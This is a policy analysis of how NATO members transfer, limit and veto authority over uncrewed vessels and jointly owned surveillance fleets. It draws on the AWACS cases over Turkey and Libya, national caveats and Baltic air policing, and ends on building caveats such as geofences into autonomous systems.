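The degree of autonomy needs the most drafting. In *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, Kuptel and Williams (2014) set out policy guidance from a multinational project led by NATO's transformation command. They treated the level of human control as a choice for each system and use, depending on the type of decision, the surroundings and the harm a wrong decision could do. They also warned that a machine is autonomous only in certain functions, such as navigation. A transfer letter that permits "high autonomy"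 is therefore too vague. A could let the vessels avoid collisions unaided, require an operator's approval before they follow a ship, and require the commander's approval before they approach one closely. The last condition fits their advice to reserve certain tasks for higher authority.

On weapons, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) repeats the principle of clear human responsibility, which does not specify who may authorize firing. If A later wanted to arm its vessels, the original transfer of operational control would not determine who held that authority.

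Commanders send crewed ships into danger, and the 2019 edition lets a holder of operational command use a force for any purpose, so such a commander could probably send an uncrewed vessel on a mission it might not survive. Ordering B's crew to sink an undamaged vessel to prevent its capture is different, because it disposes of A's property. Commanders may also be more willing to risk vessels with nobody aboard, so A should state what losses it will accept.

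The veto in the second row has a basis in current doctrine. Under the 2026 air doctrine, a transfer of authority should come with a national representative who can veto missions or tasks. British doctrine gives a similar veto to the commander of Britain's contingent. That officer keeps at least operational control and is likely to pass only tactical command to the multinational commander. If A and B both followed this practice, the maritime commander would face two vetoes, one over the vessels and one over the crew.

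### Splitting the group and sharing its sensors

A commander with operational control may not use a unit's parts separately, but this rule is hard to apply to a group of vessels that divide the work among themselves. The 2019 edition reserves the power to reorganize a unit for holders of full or operational command, and describes it as the power to give the unit's parts separate missions. That wording suggests a workable test, which is whether the vessels still share a mission. If three vessels watch the northern cable and three the southern one, all six are on the same mission and the commander has only positioned them. If two leave to escort a convoy, they have a separate mission, which operational control does not allow.

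Some orders are harder to classify. An order might send two vessels to follow a suspicious freighter for six hours and then rejoin the group. They would still be protecting the cables, so this looks like a task within the mission, but the other four vessels might be unable to cover the patrol area. A and B could avoid a dispute by allowing the commander to detach up to two vessels for up to twelve hours, provided they stay under the same commander and within reach of the control station.

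Software that distributes the work makes the limit easier to evade. Kuptel and Williams point out that the operator of an autonomous system can set a goal without giving detailed instructions. The maritime commander might tell the whole group to watch the cables and a naval harbour, and the software might then send two vessels to the harbour. The group would then have two missions, even though no officer had ordered any particular vessel to leave. It makes more sense to judge the order by the missions it contains than by who or what chose the vessels. Otherwise the commander could use the software to exercise a power that A had withheld.

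The size of the unit also matters, and NATO's definition, which refers to "the units concerned", does not fix it. If A transfers six vessels as one unit, the commander must keep them together, but if A transfers them as six separate units, the commander may give each a different mission, even under operational control. Separate units might suit vessels that can work alone, but would be a mistake for vessels that relay one another's radio signals, because removing two could cut off the rest. In either case, B's crew and its single control station remain one unit unless B's letter provides otherwise.

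Sensors are a harder case because a radar can serve a second user without leaving its vessel. Suppose an air commander wants the vessels' radar to watch for drones while the maritime commander uses the vessels to guard cables. Sharing the existing radar picture does not seem to be separate employment, because the vessels keep doing the same work. Giving the air commander control over where the radar points probably is separate employment, because part of each vessel would then have a different mission. NATO's definitions do not address this, and an ally could argue that "components" means subunits, not equipment.

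Under NATO's 2026 space doctrine, nations should keep command of their satellites, but a NATO space commander could receive operational control of the "data, products and services" that they provide. A could follow this model and transfer its radar picture on different terms from the vessels.

Sweden has bought a similar service from Saildrone, a company that will deploy and operate four uncrewed vessels in the Baltic for 360 days each and send what they find to the Swedish armed forces, according to MarineLink's *Saildrone Selected for Baltic Sea Maritime Domain Mission with Swedish Armed Forces* (2026). Anyone who transfers data separately should also state who may receive it and for what purposes, since a radar track can help a pilot aim a weapon.

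### Changing software during the operation

A's engineers find a fault in the collision-avoidance software while the six vessels are on patrol. Their repair would also make the vessels keep 500 metres from other ships instead of 200. At that distance the cameras cannot read a ship's name, which the maritime commander needs for the mission.

A has a good argument that it may install the update. It never gave up full command, and software maintenance resembles the supply and services that fall under administrative control, which nations always keep. If A could not repair its own vessels, it might have to leave them at sea with a fault that it knows endangers other ships.

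In reply, the commander can cite NATO's definition of administrative control, which covers matters "not included in the operational missions" of the force. How close a vessel goes to a ship it has to identify is part of the mission, so this update is not purely administrative. The update would also make the plan unreliable. Kuptel and Williams held that commanders and operators must fully understand how an autonomous system will respond in battle, which they cannot do if its behaviour changes without warning. Certification also becomes less useful, because NATO assessed the vessels with the old software.

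The commander has the better case on changes that affect the mission, though NATO's doctrine does not settle the question. A may repair its vessels, and may withdraw them if the commander objects, but it should not leave them in the operation with unannounced changes to their behaviour. The commander would notice a withdrawal and could send another ship to guard the cables, but after an unannounced change would still rely on the vessels to read ships' names.

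The maritime commander has even less power to demand software changes. If the vessels keep mistaking C's fishing boats for intruders, the commander can move the patrol boundary, which is an order in digital form, but cannot require A's engineers to rewrite the recognition software. Operational command would help only a little. The 2019 edition excludes both administration and logistics from operational command, while the 2022 capstone doctrine excludes only administration. A commander with operational command might therefore claim a say in when maintenance happens, but hardly in what the engineers write.

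A technical arrangement can settle most of this by sorting changes according to their effect:

- A may install a repair that leaves behaviour unchanged after telling B's crew.
- A change that affects speed, distance, recognition or the stop function needs 48 hours' notice, and the commander may postpone it for an agreed period.
- A may install an urgent security repair at once, but must tell the crew and the commander before the vessels resume their mission.

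Testing should come before any change in behaviour. Kuptel and Williams noted that a simulator can run the same algorithms as the real system, so people can find control flaws before an operation. B's crew could rehearse with the new version and then try it on one vessel, with the old version ready to restore.

A can delegate some of the maintenance. British doctrine allows a unit to come under another organization's administrative control "for certain matters" when a complete change is unnecessary. A could use the same arrangement to let B install routine updates while A keeps control of the code. A would have to give this authority to B because the maritime commander cannot hold it.

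### The powers over the six vessels

Suppose A transfers operational control of the six vessels as one unit, to watch the cables in a named area for six months, and B transfers its crew on the same terms. The commander's powers in the first two rows below follow from NATO doctrine. A and B would have to write the other entries themselves.

| Power | NATO maritime commander | Nation A, the owner | Nation B, the operator |
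|---|---|---|---|
| Assign a mission | Any cable-watching mission in the area during the six months | Sets the limits and may withdraw the vessels | Sets limits for its crew and may withdraw it |
| Retask | May send the group to another cable | May veto through its representative | Carries out the order, or vetoes it |
| Change the degree of autonomy | Chooses among the approved settings | Approves the settings | May always take manual control |
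| Release weapons | None aboard | Must agree before anyone fits them | Must agree before its crew uses them |
| Alter software or mission data | Sets patrol boundaries; may postpone some updates | Writes and approves software | Loads boundaries and routine updates |
| Stop | May order a stop | May order a stop through an agreed channel | Operates the stop control, and may act first in an emergency |
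| Recover | May order the vessels home | Salvages and repairs them | Steers them home |
| Destroy | May ask | Decides | Acts only with A's consent |

Nation C has no column because neither transfer gives it any degree of authority. It can still set conditions for vessels in its waters, and A and B need its agreement before the patrol begins.

### A narrow transfer or a broad one

The transfer in the table is narrow. A broad transfer would give the commander operational command of six separate vessels for any task anywhere in the area of the operation, along with some authority over logistics. B would have to transfer its crew on equally broad terms.

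A narrow transfer keeps the vessels on work close to what A tested them for. Kuptel and Williams observed that algorithms tuned closely to one situation may perform worse in an unexpected one. A patrol vessel that performs well over open-sea cables, for example, may do badly in a crowded harbour. A can also explain a limited mission more easily to its parliament, and all three parties can tell when an order exceeds the limits. However, a narrow transfer can delay a response. If someone cuts a cable 20 nautical miles outside the named area, the six vessels may be the nearest help, but the commander must ask two governments before sending them.

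The argument for a broad transfer is that it saves time and uses scarce equipment efficiently. NATO's air doctrine favours control by a single commander because separate users might divide aircraft into small groups and give them unsuitable tasks. The same reasoning applies to uncrewed vessels, especially while the United States is reducing what it offers. A commander with broad authority could send two vessels to the cut cable at once and leave four on patrol. However, A might learn of a new use only after something had gone wrong, and B's crew might be given work it had never trained for.

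For the six vessels, a narrow transfer with a few extensions agreed in advance seems better. A and B could let the commander send the vessels up to 50 nautical miles outside the area for 24 hours to protect a damaged cable or save life, and tell both governments at the same time. The 2011 edition of NATO's doctrine offers a precedent, saying that an order that sets up a supporting force should state what authority, if any, the force has to leave its mission in an emergency.

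A broad transfer makes more sense for simple, cheap vessels that each work alone and that A has tested in many settings. Even then, A should keep control of the software, because broader tasking does not give the commander's staff the knowledge to change it safely.

### Signs of a badly drafted transfer

A drafter can find many faults by looking for what the documents omit:

- They list the vessels but not the control station, the crew or the radio links.
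- They grant operational control without defining the unit, so nobody can tell whether the commander may split it.
- A's letter and B's letter use different degrees of authority, areas or end dates.
- They approve "autonomous operation" without listing the functions that need a person's approval.
- They record no software version and require no notice of a change.
- They end on a date but make no provision for vessels still at sea.
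- They assign a veto to a nation but name no post that can use it at three in the morning.
- They do not cover a vessel that is adrift, damaged or about to fall into hostile hands.

Some drafters leave such gaps on purpose and expect NATO doctrine to fill them. That works only where the doctrine covers the point and both nations accept it. The 2026 air doctrine records reservations by France, Croatia and Sweden, so A and B should check whether either has a reservation to any passage their arrangement depends on.

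## Systems that several nations own or crew together

Nation A can take its six patrol vessels home because it owns them. NATO itself owns and operates two fleets of surveillance aircraft, and no member can claim a particular aircraft in either fleet. A government that objects to one of their missions needs another way to act on its objection. Germany has faced this problem twice, and both times it acted through the personnel it had supplied.

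### Who owns, crews and tasks NATO's surveillance fleets

The newer fleet, Alliance Ground Surveillance, has five RQ-4D drones at Sigonella in Sicily. They are a version of the American Global Hawk, a large high-altitude drone, and their radar tracks movement on land and at sea in any weather. The older fleet has 14 AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) aircraft, modified Boeing 707s that carry a radar dome and fly from Geilenkirchen in Germany. The table draws on what NATO published about the drones in July 2025 and on NATO's *AWACS* (March 2026).

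| | RQ-4D drones | AWACS aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | All allies since March 2022; 15 nations bought the system | NATO; 16 nations are full members of the programme |
| People | Pilots, sensor operators and analysts on the ground | Three flight crew and about 12 mission crew aboard; 19 countries supply personnel |
| Tasks come from | SACEUR's headquarters, in coordination with Air Command at Ramstein | SACEUR, through the force commander |
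| Who pays | All allies, through NATO's common funding for operations, support, infrastructure and satellite links | The programme nations, which have spent or committed about $13 billion since the first purchase |

The AWACS figure includes a $1 billion upgrade that should keep the aircraft flying until 2035. For the drones, Britain and France agreed in 2012 to make their own surveillance aircraft available, partly in place of money.

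The entry on AWACS tasking required choosing between two NATO statements. In one, the force commander reports to SACEUR. In the other, the force flies missions "as instructed by" NAPMA, the programme's management agency. The first is more likely to describe operations. According to NAPMA's *NATO's eye in the SKY*, the programme's board, which has one member from each participating nation, has authority mainly over technical, financial and contractual matters. The agency's one power that could stop an aircraft is its general manager's shared responsibility for certifying that the fleet is safe to fly. That power presumably covers safety faults, not a government's objection to a mission.

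The crews of unarmed AWACS aircraft direct armed aircraft. Over Libya in 2011, they commanded and controlled all of NATO's air operations and gave fighters their orders in real time, according to NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011). A radar specialist from a country that has refused to join a war could therefore guide an air strike. Each government keeps full command of the specialists it sends, but no government has full command of the aircraft.

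### The flights over Turkey in 2003

In February 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Turkey felt threatened and asked its allies for consultations. NATO's Defence Planning Committee authorized AWACS flights on 19 February. Two aircraft moved from Geilenkirchen to Konya in Turkey a week later, and two more followed in March. By 17 April the aircraft had flown 105 missions, all with Germans aboard, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008). Germans made up about a third of the crews.

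The German government called the flights routine and did not ask the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to approve them. The FDP, a liberal party then in opposition, objected that the aircraft could serve as a control centre for air combat. On 20 March, the day the invasion began, new rules of engagement allowed NATO forces defending Turkish airspace to attack any aircraft with recognizably hostile intent. That day the Bundestag voted 303 to 274 against a motion calling on the government to seek its approval.

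The FDP then asked the court to suspend German participation until parliament approved it. The government replied that the aircraft could not carry out their defensive mission without their many German crew members. On 25 March the Federal Constitutional Court (2003) refused the request. It weighed parliament's rights against the government's freedom in foreign policy, and counted the unit's reduced ability to function among the harms of a withdrawal.

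No German left the aircraft, so the case had no effect on the fleet. The German government had said several times that it would withdraw its soldiers if Turkey joined the war, but Turkey stayed out. Nobody tested the claim that the aircraft could not do their job without Germans, and the government had an interest in making that claim.

In May 2008 the court ruled that the government should have obtained parliament's approval. German soldiers need a mandate when there is a concrete expectation that they will be involved in armed conflict, even if no fighting follows. This requires tangible evidence, beyond the mere possibility of fighting, that the deployment may lead to the use of force, and the soldiers' involvement must be expected to be imminent.

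The judges gave no legal weight to the government's phrase "alliance routine" and said that courts should resolve doubtful cases in parliament's favour. In an emergency the government may send soldiers first, but must then consult parliament without delay and recall the soldiers if parliament demands it. The ruling came five years too late to affect the flights over Turkey, but later governments knew from it when they would have to ask for a vote or bring their crews home.

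### The withdrawal over Libya in 2011

NATO's AWACS aircraft, with Germans among the crews, began watching Libyan airspace around the clock on 7 March 2011. *Stopp der Überwachung des libyschen Luftraums durch AWACS-Luftfahrzeuge* (Höger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2011), a motion by members of the Left party, called for an end to the flights. On 17 March, the United Nations Security Council passed its resolution on protecting Libyan civilians. Germany abstained and decided not to send soldiers.

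NATO then began enforcing an arms embargo at sea, and Germany withdrew from the alliance's missions in the Mediterranean. SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011) reports that Germany removed 60 to 70 soldiers from the AWACS flights and returned four ships, with 550 people, to national command. In Pakistan Today's *Germany plans Afghan-Mediterranean AWACS shuffle*, defence minister Thomas de Maizière explained that pure reconnaissance needed no mandate, but possible participation in combat operations did, and that the government did not want to seek one. The aircraft and their equipment were unchanged, so the need for a mandate depended on how NATO would use them.

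Westerwelle (2011) said in *Speech by Foreign Minister Guido Westerwelle to the German Bundestag* that keeping Germans aboard would have been unconstitutional. He also said that the aircraft "could not fly off Libya" without replacements, who would come from crews then serving in Afghanistan.

Germany had also stayed out of the AWACS mission in Afghanistan. It had turned down NATO's request for crew members in January, according to the Centre for Eastern Studies' *The German mission in Afghanistan depends on local elections* (2011). The mission began on 15 January without German crew members, and Westerwelle told parliament that NATO's experts had considered this feasible. The situation changed when NATO needed crews for Libya as well.

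DW's *Troop boost* (2011) reports that the Bundestag voted 407 to 113 on 25 March to send up to 300 air force personnel to the Afghan mission, which the government said would free allied troops for Libya. The mandate in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* (2011) ran until 31 January 2012 and left the ceiling for German troops in Afghanistan at 5,350. De Maizière denied that the deployment was a direct exchange, but in practice it was close to one.

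The fleet kept flying over the Mediterranean. Visser (2018), in *2011 NATO E-3s during Operation Unified Protector*, counts 247 missions and 2,120 flying hours over about eight months. The detachment at Trapani in Sicily had about 100 people, including two complete crews and a reserve. After an uncoordinated first week, the allies divided the day into eight-hour shifts. American and British radar aircraft flew mainly by day, NATO's flew mainly in the evening and at night, and French aircraft also took shifts. A NATO AWACS flew the operation's last mission on 31 October.

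These figures do not isolate the effect of the German withdrawal. Visser attributes the shared shifts to the size of the task and does not mention the missing Germans. Their absence may have meant fewer flights or less rest for other crews, but it did not ground the aircraft. Westerwelle's warning would have been right only if the fleet had no replacements. The main effect seems to have been a reshuffle of crews between two operations, part of which Germany covered by joining the Afghan mission.

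### Withdrawing people as a veto

A nation that cannot switch off a shared aircraft can still withdraw its crew members from it. Germany could have blocked the 2011 operation, because NATO decides by consensus. Instead it withdrew its crews, which let its allies go ahead while Germany stayed out of the fighting.

Withdrawing its crew members gives a nation a slow and often incomplete veto. The nation cannot end a flight already in the air unless it persuades the NATO commander to order the aircraft home. If it supplies a third of a 15-person AWACS crew, its withdrawal leaves five seats empty. The effect depends on how quickly other nations can fill those seats with qualified people, and in 2011 they could draw on crews in Afghanistan.

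Automation makes it harder for a nation to stop a shared system by recalling its staff, because the system needs fewer people. The RQ-4D has nobody aboard, but it still needs pilots, analysts and maintenance staff at Sigonella, so a nation that supplies many of them could disrupt operations by recalling them. Suppose that better software lets three operators, each from a different nation, run a jointly owned fleet that once needed fifteen. If one nation objects to a mission and recalls its operator, the other two operators can probably keep the fleet on that mission by working longer shifts, even though the objecting nation still owns part of the fleet.

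Germany's legal safeguard could weaken for the same reason, because the court's test depends on whether German soldiers are involved. A German in Sicily who guided an allied strike from a drone's control station would probably meet that test. The test less clearly covers a drone that Germany partly owned but no German operated. A future court might extend parliament's role to such a case, but a government could argue that it had deployed nobody.

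A government that wants lasting influence over an automated fleet should get its veto in writing and not rely on its share of the staff. Smaller crews may make each remaining person more important. If one nation supplies the only two engineers who can load mission data, their departure could stop a fleet that would easily survive the loss of 20 radar operators. But the other owners would have good reason to train substitutes once they noticed the risk.

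### Task Force X in the Baltic

In newer arrangements, nations often pool what their systems detect, but each keeps ownership of its own systems. NATO's Task Force X works at least partly this way. *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations*, from NATO's maritime research centre (CMRE), describes live data from several tens of assets in the Baltic, including Task Force X systems, reaching the networks of a 2025 NATO exercise.

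CMRE describes this exchange of data but does not name the authority that tasks the systems. NATO's Maritime Command has operational command of the alliance's standing naval groups, but that command does not extend to a national drone just because the drone shares its radar contacts with NATO. The owner still sets the drone's tasks unless it has transferred authority over the drone.

This form of pooling gives the owner an easy veto, since it can cut the data feed or withdraw the drone. Several allies may rely on one nation's drones to watch a stretch of cable and lose sight of it without warning. Giving notice before ending the feed would be a small burden for the owner.

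### Automated defences on the eastern flank

NATO plans to connect national systems much more closely along its border with Russia and Belarus. TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* describes the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative as an AI-assisted network of sensors and drones. In *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’*, Ruitenberg (2026) quotes a Latvian commander on why to keep people out of such a zone. The commander said that "any movement is destroyed" in the contested strip between the two armies in Ukraine.

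Adamowski (2026) reports in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* that the counter-drone part is due to reach an initial capability in 2027. Teige (2026) reports in *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense* that NATO's Allied Land Command is pursuing the project with a first group of eight countries. One of them, Latvia, hosted trials in October to find out whether equipment from different suppliers could detect and respond to drones together.

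Leading the project does not by itself give Land Command authority to task the eight countries' weapons. It would need a transfer of authority from each country, or a standing arrangement that places the weapons under SACEUR. The participants should also settle whether a NATO operator may assign a target to another country's interceptor, which is tasking, or may only pass on a warning, which is not. Both would use the same data link.

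Withdrawing people would be of little use as a veto here, because an interceptor may have to launch within minutes of a detection. The German court considered a similar problem in 2008. It wrote that soldiers may already be involved in armed operations, and parliament's approval already necessary, once integrated NATO procedures have begun that "in practice can scarcely be reversed" before force is used. The court was writing about alliance procedures in general, but its reasoning suits an automated defence line well. A parliament that wants a say would have to exercise it before its country connects its weapons. After that, the country's practical veto is a switch that disconnects its own sensors and interceptors, and the country should test how using that switch affects its neighbours' defences.

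### The uncrewed fleet in the Gulf

The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in September 2021 to bring uncrewed systems into its operations around the Arabian Peninsula. American commanders later set a goal of 100 uncrewed vessels, with partner nations supplying most of them.

As in other coalitions outside NATO, an American commander can task a partner's vessel only as far as that partner has agreed. One partner might grant tactical control for a patrol, while another shares only its camera pictures and keeps its operators under national orders. The fleet's size is therefore a poor guide to how many vessels its commander can redirect or stop. It would be more useful to list how much authority the commander has over each vessel and the telephone number of the person who can stop it.

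### Joint ownership or national contributions

Jointly owned fleets take a long time to acquire. NATO defined its ground surveillance project in 1995 and then dropped several designs. It signed the contract in May 2012, received the first drone at Sigonella in November 2019 and completed the handover in March 2022. A nation that already owns suitable drones can offer them as soon as its government agrees.

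An existing joint fleet can move fast once the allies agree on the mission, as the one-week deployment to Konya showed. Reaching agreement takes longer. In February 2016 defence ministers decided in principle that AWACS aircraft would help the coalition against Islamic State, the armed group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria, but the first flight did not take place until 20 October.

The strongest argument for joint ownership is cost. NATO describes the $13 billion AWACS bill as prohibitive for any single country, and the programme gives a small member such as Luxembourg a share in a fleet it could never buy alone. However, each nation also helps to pay for aircraft that may fly missions it has refused to join. The cost argument is weaker for small patrol drones, which many nations can afford separately.

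A nation can veto the use of a system much more easily when it owns the system and supplies the operators, because it can withdraw both. The AWACS force will soon include both national contributions and jointly owned aircraft. Britain is to contribute three E-7 Wedgetail radar aircraft with all-British crews, so a British refusal would remove all three. If Germany refused, the 14 NATO aircraft would remain available but without their German crew members.

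NATO is also mixing the two models in its plans for replacing AWACS. Since February 2026 it has been developing a network that will connect NATO-owned, multinational and national systems in the air, on the ground, at sea and in space. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in April that ten nations had agreed to buy the replacement aircraft, and Table.Media's *Airspace surveillance* (2026) reported that the GlobalEye had been chosen. Under these plans, a government that objects to an operation may have to withdraw its own drones from the network, recall its people from the joint aircraft and decide whether to keep sharing its data.

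Joint ownership is usually worth the weaker veto for expensive aircraft that nations need only part of the time. National ownership with a clear transfer of authority seems better for cheap uncrewed vessels and drones, because it saves years of procurement and keeps the right to withdraw them simple.

Nations that do choose joint ownership could protect a reluctant member without relying on crews by setting limits like those on the 2016 mission. NATO's AWACS aircraft gave the coalition a picture of the airspace but did not coordinate air strikes or control fighters, and they flew only over Turkey or in international airspace. Those limits did not depend on who was aboard, so they would work equally well for a fleet with hardly any crew. The owners could write similar limits into the founding agreement, along with the table of powers for the system, and name a post in each nation whose holder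 may refuse a new type of mission before it begins.

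## Applying national caveats to a machine

The limits on NATO's 2016 AWACS flights applied to the whole mission, whoever was aboard. A national caveat applies only to the forces of the nation that sets it, so two ships in the same patrol line may have different limits. Crews manage this by learning their government's rules and refusing orders that would break them, but Nation A's six uncrewed vessels have nobody aboard who could refuse. Before the patrol begins, A and B have to decide whether each limit will be built into the vessels' software, built into the control station or left to an operator to remember.

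### What caveats limit and how nations declare them

Caveats set where a force may go, which weapons it may use, what tasks it may take on and whose permission it needs. Tidey's *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?* reports that some allies in Afghanistan restricted the areas where their troops could serve, and some required their senior officer to get permission from home before joining a new operation. Saideman and Auerswald's *Comparing Caveats* reports that others barred whole types of operation or told troops not to fire unless fired upon. In air defence, a caveat may also set the evidence a pilot needs before shooting down an object. One nation may accept radar readings alone, while another may require the pilot to see the object first.

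Some caveats come from law, and allies that share a legal rule can still apply it differently. Goddard (2017), in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, gives the example of economic targets. The United States considers some of them lawful because they sustain an enemy's war effort, but many of its allies would consider them civilian. A software setting that permits "lawful targets only" would therefore reflect the legal views of whichever nation wrote it.

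Nations normally report their official caveats to NATO and to the other contingents, but they are less open about unofficial ones. Commanders may discover these only when a contingent refuses an order. Saideman and Auerswald's interviews suggest that violence in the Kosovan town of Mitrovica in 2008 may have exposed several. Officers also told Saideman and Auerswald of "soft caveats", limits that a deployed unit imposes on itself because it fears a political reaction at home. Coalition staffs often draw up a matrix of each nation's position on the issues likely to arise, but it can include only what nations disclose.

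Operators may apply soft caveats to a machine that has none of its own. If a crew never selects a permitted mode, the vessel is as limited as it would be if software locked that mode, and the commander may not notice.

### How caveats combine with rules of engagement

According to Jozwiak (2025), in *As NATO Mulls Response To Trespassing Russian Warplanes*, the North Atlantic Council unanimously sets the rules of engagement for each NATO operation, SACEUR carries them out, and NATO keeps them secret. Nations then add their caveats. Goddard explains that forces can then have to comply with both national and coalition rules at the same time.

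A nation can tighten NATO's rules for its own forces but cannot loosen them. Its ship may fire warning shots, for example, only if both NATO and the nation permit them. A government that wants more freedom has to act under its own command, as Turkey did when it shot down a Russian aircraft near the Syrian border in 2015. Poland likewise said in September 2025 that it would shoot down drones with or without NATO's permission (Defense One, 2025).

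Nations may read the same written rules differently. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, told the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that not every ally reads the rules of engagement as broadly as Poland does. Who decides also varies. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, told Defense One that the decision on how to respond to an incursion may rest with the pilot or go up to SACEUR.

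Goddard describes two ways for a coalition to handle such differences. All members can adopt the strictest position that any of them holds on each point, which is simple but stops some of them from doing things they consider lawful. Or each member can follow its own rules, which means the commander must remember who may do what. Most coalitions settle somewhere between the two. When one nation owns a vessel and another operates it, both nations' caveats apply at once, so the stricter rule in effect governs the vessel, even in a coalition that otherwise lets each member follow its own rules.

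### The red-card holder

Soldiers use the term "red-card holder" for the national officer who can veto a mission. The officer follows government instructions, some of which leave the decision to the officer. But Saideman and Auerswald found that red-card holders in Afghanistan quite often had to call their governments, which took time and could cause controversy.

Goddard explains that for a planned attack, the coalition commander and the red-card holders usually consider the target in parallel. The holders come from each nation whose equipment and personnel may carry out the attack. Each holder needs national legal advice and enough imagery and intelligence to make an informed decision.

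This procedure assumes that the officers can see what a mission involves before it starts. If the commander gives the six vessels only a goal, such as finding out why a freighter has slowed above a cable, A's officer might approve it without knowing that one vessel will cross the freighter's bow. The officers could instead approve a list of tasks that the software may choose from, and treat any other task as a new request.

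### What caveats cost in Afghanistan and Libya

NATO's commanders in Afghanistan faced between 50 and 80 known restrictions, plus an unknown number of informal ones, according to Saideman and Auerswald. Their study covers 2003 to 2009 and draws on about 85 interviews with officers and officials. General John Craddock, then SACEUR, said caveats increased the risk to every service member in the country. Some soldiers called the most restricted contingents "rations-consumers".

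The count is rough because it comes from remarks by two NATO generals, one in October 2006 and one in June 2008, and gives a minor limit the same weight as one that keeps a whole battalion out of the fighting. According to the study, restrictions and troop shortages together eased the pressure on insurgents and forced the United States to nearly double its force in 2009. Because this claim combines the two causes, it does not show how many of the extra soldiers were needed to make up for caveats. *Fighting against allies* (2014), a thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, treats caveats as a wider problem and connects them with security crises in Rwanda, Bosnia and Kosovo.

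Saideman and Auerswald have firmer evidence on why nations impose caveats. The parties in a coalition government have to bargain over a deployment, and the reluctant ones ask for conditions. Presidents and single-party governments tend to impose fewer caveats, but much depends on the leader's experience. In 2009 Canada's troops were among the least restricted and Germany's among the most, though Canada had earlier set fairly tight limits too. A partner's caveats may therefore change after an election, so the settings on a shared system should be easy to change.

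NATO tried to reduce caveats at its Riga summit in November 2006. Commanders of the Afghan force, which then had about 32,000 troops in 37 national contingents, said the restrictions were holding back the fight against the Taliban (OODA Loop, 2006). The talks achieved little. Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Tidey that this was partly because caveats are political decisions about whether a country's citizens will kill or die for NATO. Each government answers to its own voters for those decisions, even when other leaders urge it to drop its caveats.

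The evidence on Libya is more about why countries impose caveats than about the problems they cause. In *NATO in Afghanistan*, Auerswald and Saideman also assess the 2011 Libya campaign and find that the domestic politics behind caveats was not unique to Afghanistan. Germany's withdrawal of its AWACS crews that year fits this account.

### The dispute over air policing

Under NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission, allies take turns patrolling the skies of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have no fighter jets of their own. In September 2025 the mission became the centre of a new argument about caveats. Nearly 20 drones entered Polish airspace on 10 September, and Polish and allied forces shot some of them down. Nine days later, three Russian MiG fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and allied jets escorted them out.

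When defence ministers met in Brussels on 15 October, most allies called for fewer caveats in northern and eastern Europe. Tidey reports that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, had said earlier that week that caveats "are holding us back". Matthew Whitaker, the US ambassador to NATO, said that caveats on fighter jets in particular made it harder for SACEUR to respond immediately. The Dutch minister, Ruben Brekelmans, wanted a single set of rules. The Swedish minister, Pål Jonson, recommended Sweden's practice of letting the pilot or the ship's commander decide.

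NATO officials replied that caveats had not been a problem over Poland, and Rutte agreed that allies had responded as they should. According to the US Department of Defense, Dutch F-35s under NATO command had shot down several drones. Both sides could be right, because a caveat matters only when the nearest jets have to wait for an answer from home. Jozwiak gave the hypothetical case of Italian jets over Poland, which would need approval from Rome, perhaps from a military chief or the prime minister. In RUSI's *NATO agonizes over leaky air defenses while Russian threat grows* (2025), Lungescu asked for less than the ministers did, calling for "greater clarity" about the limits so that SACEUR could plan around them.

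Practice then changed before the rules did. A Romanian F-16 shot down a stray drone over Estonia on 19 May 2026, and a French Rafale shot down another over Latvia on 8 June. These were the Baltic air policing mission's first shots in 22 years, according to Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, and Latvia's defence minister said that NATO's command had decided to shoot down the second drone. DroneXL (2026) reported that allies were by then discussing a plan that would also let SACEUR move air defences between countries and set alert levels without each capital's formal approval.

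At their Ankara summit in July, the allies agreed to turn the Baltic air policing mission into an air defence mission. The change took effect on 1 August, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*. SACEUR now holds the authority to open fire, which passes to the pilot through an air operations centre at Uedem, Germany. Allies no longer need to consult at political level before shooting down a drone, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026).

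What happened to the caveats is less clear. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that no restriction would now stop a pilot from firing once the threat and the risk to people below were clear. He declined to give details of the new authority, and Großwald notes that nations may still attach caveats to their own jets. Italian jets shot down a drone over Latvia on 14 August (Connor, *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia*, 2026) and another over Lithuania on 15 September (Daily Baltic, *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August*, 2026). Allied jets can evidently fire under the new arrangement, but Rome may have dropped a caveat, approved such shots in advance or never had a caveat that applied.

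### Three ways to build in a caveat

A pilot can apply a national caveat to a case that nobody foresaw, but the caveat must be defined more precisely for a machine. Around 2020 CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed out that NATO had no common standard for autonomous weapons, and asked which of their limits should be adjustable and at what level of command. NATO's AI principles, adopted in 2021, do not specify this, so the nations that share a system have to decide.

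A geographic limit, or geofence, is a line on the vessel's digital chart that the software prevents the vessel from crossing. It suits a caveat such as "stay out of nation D's waters", and all parties can check it on a map. However, it limits where the vessel can go, not how far its equipment can reach, so a vessel one kilometre inside the line can still film a harbour beyond it. The software applies an exception such as "unless to save life" only if someone programs it.

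The limit also fails if the vessel's navigation system gives the wrong position. European Pravda attributes most of the recent drone incursions to Ukrainian drones that strayed after Russian electronic warfare disrupted them. Similar interference could send a patrol vessel across the line while its chart still shows the line ahead. Setting the line a few kilometres short of the real boundary would help, but the vessel could then watch less of the sea.

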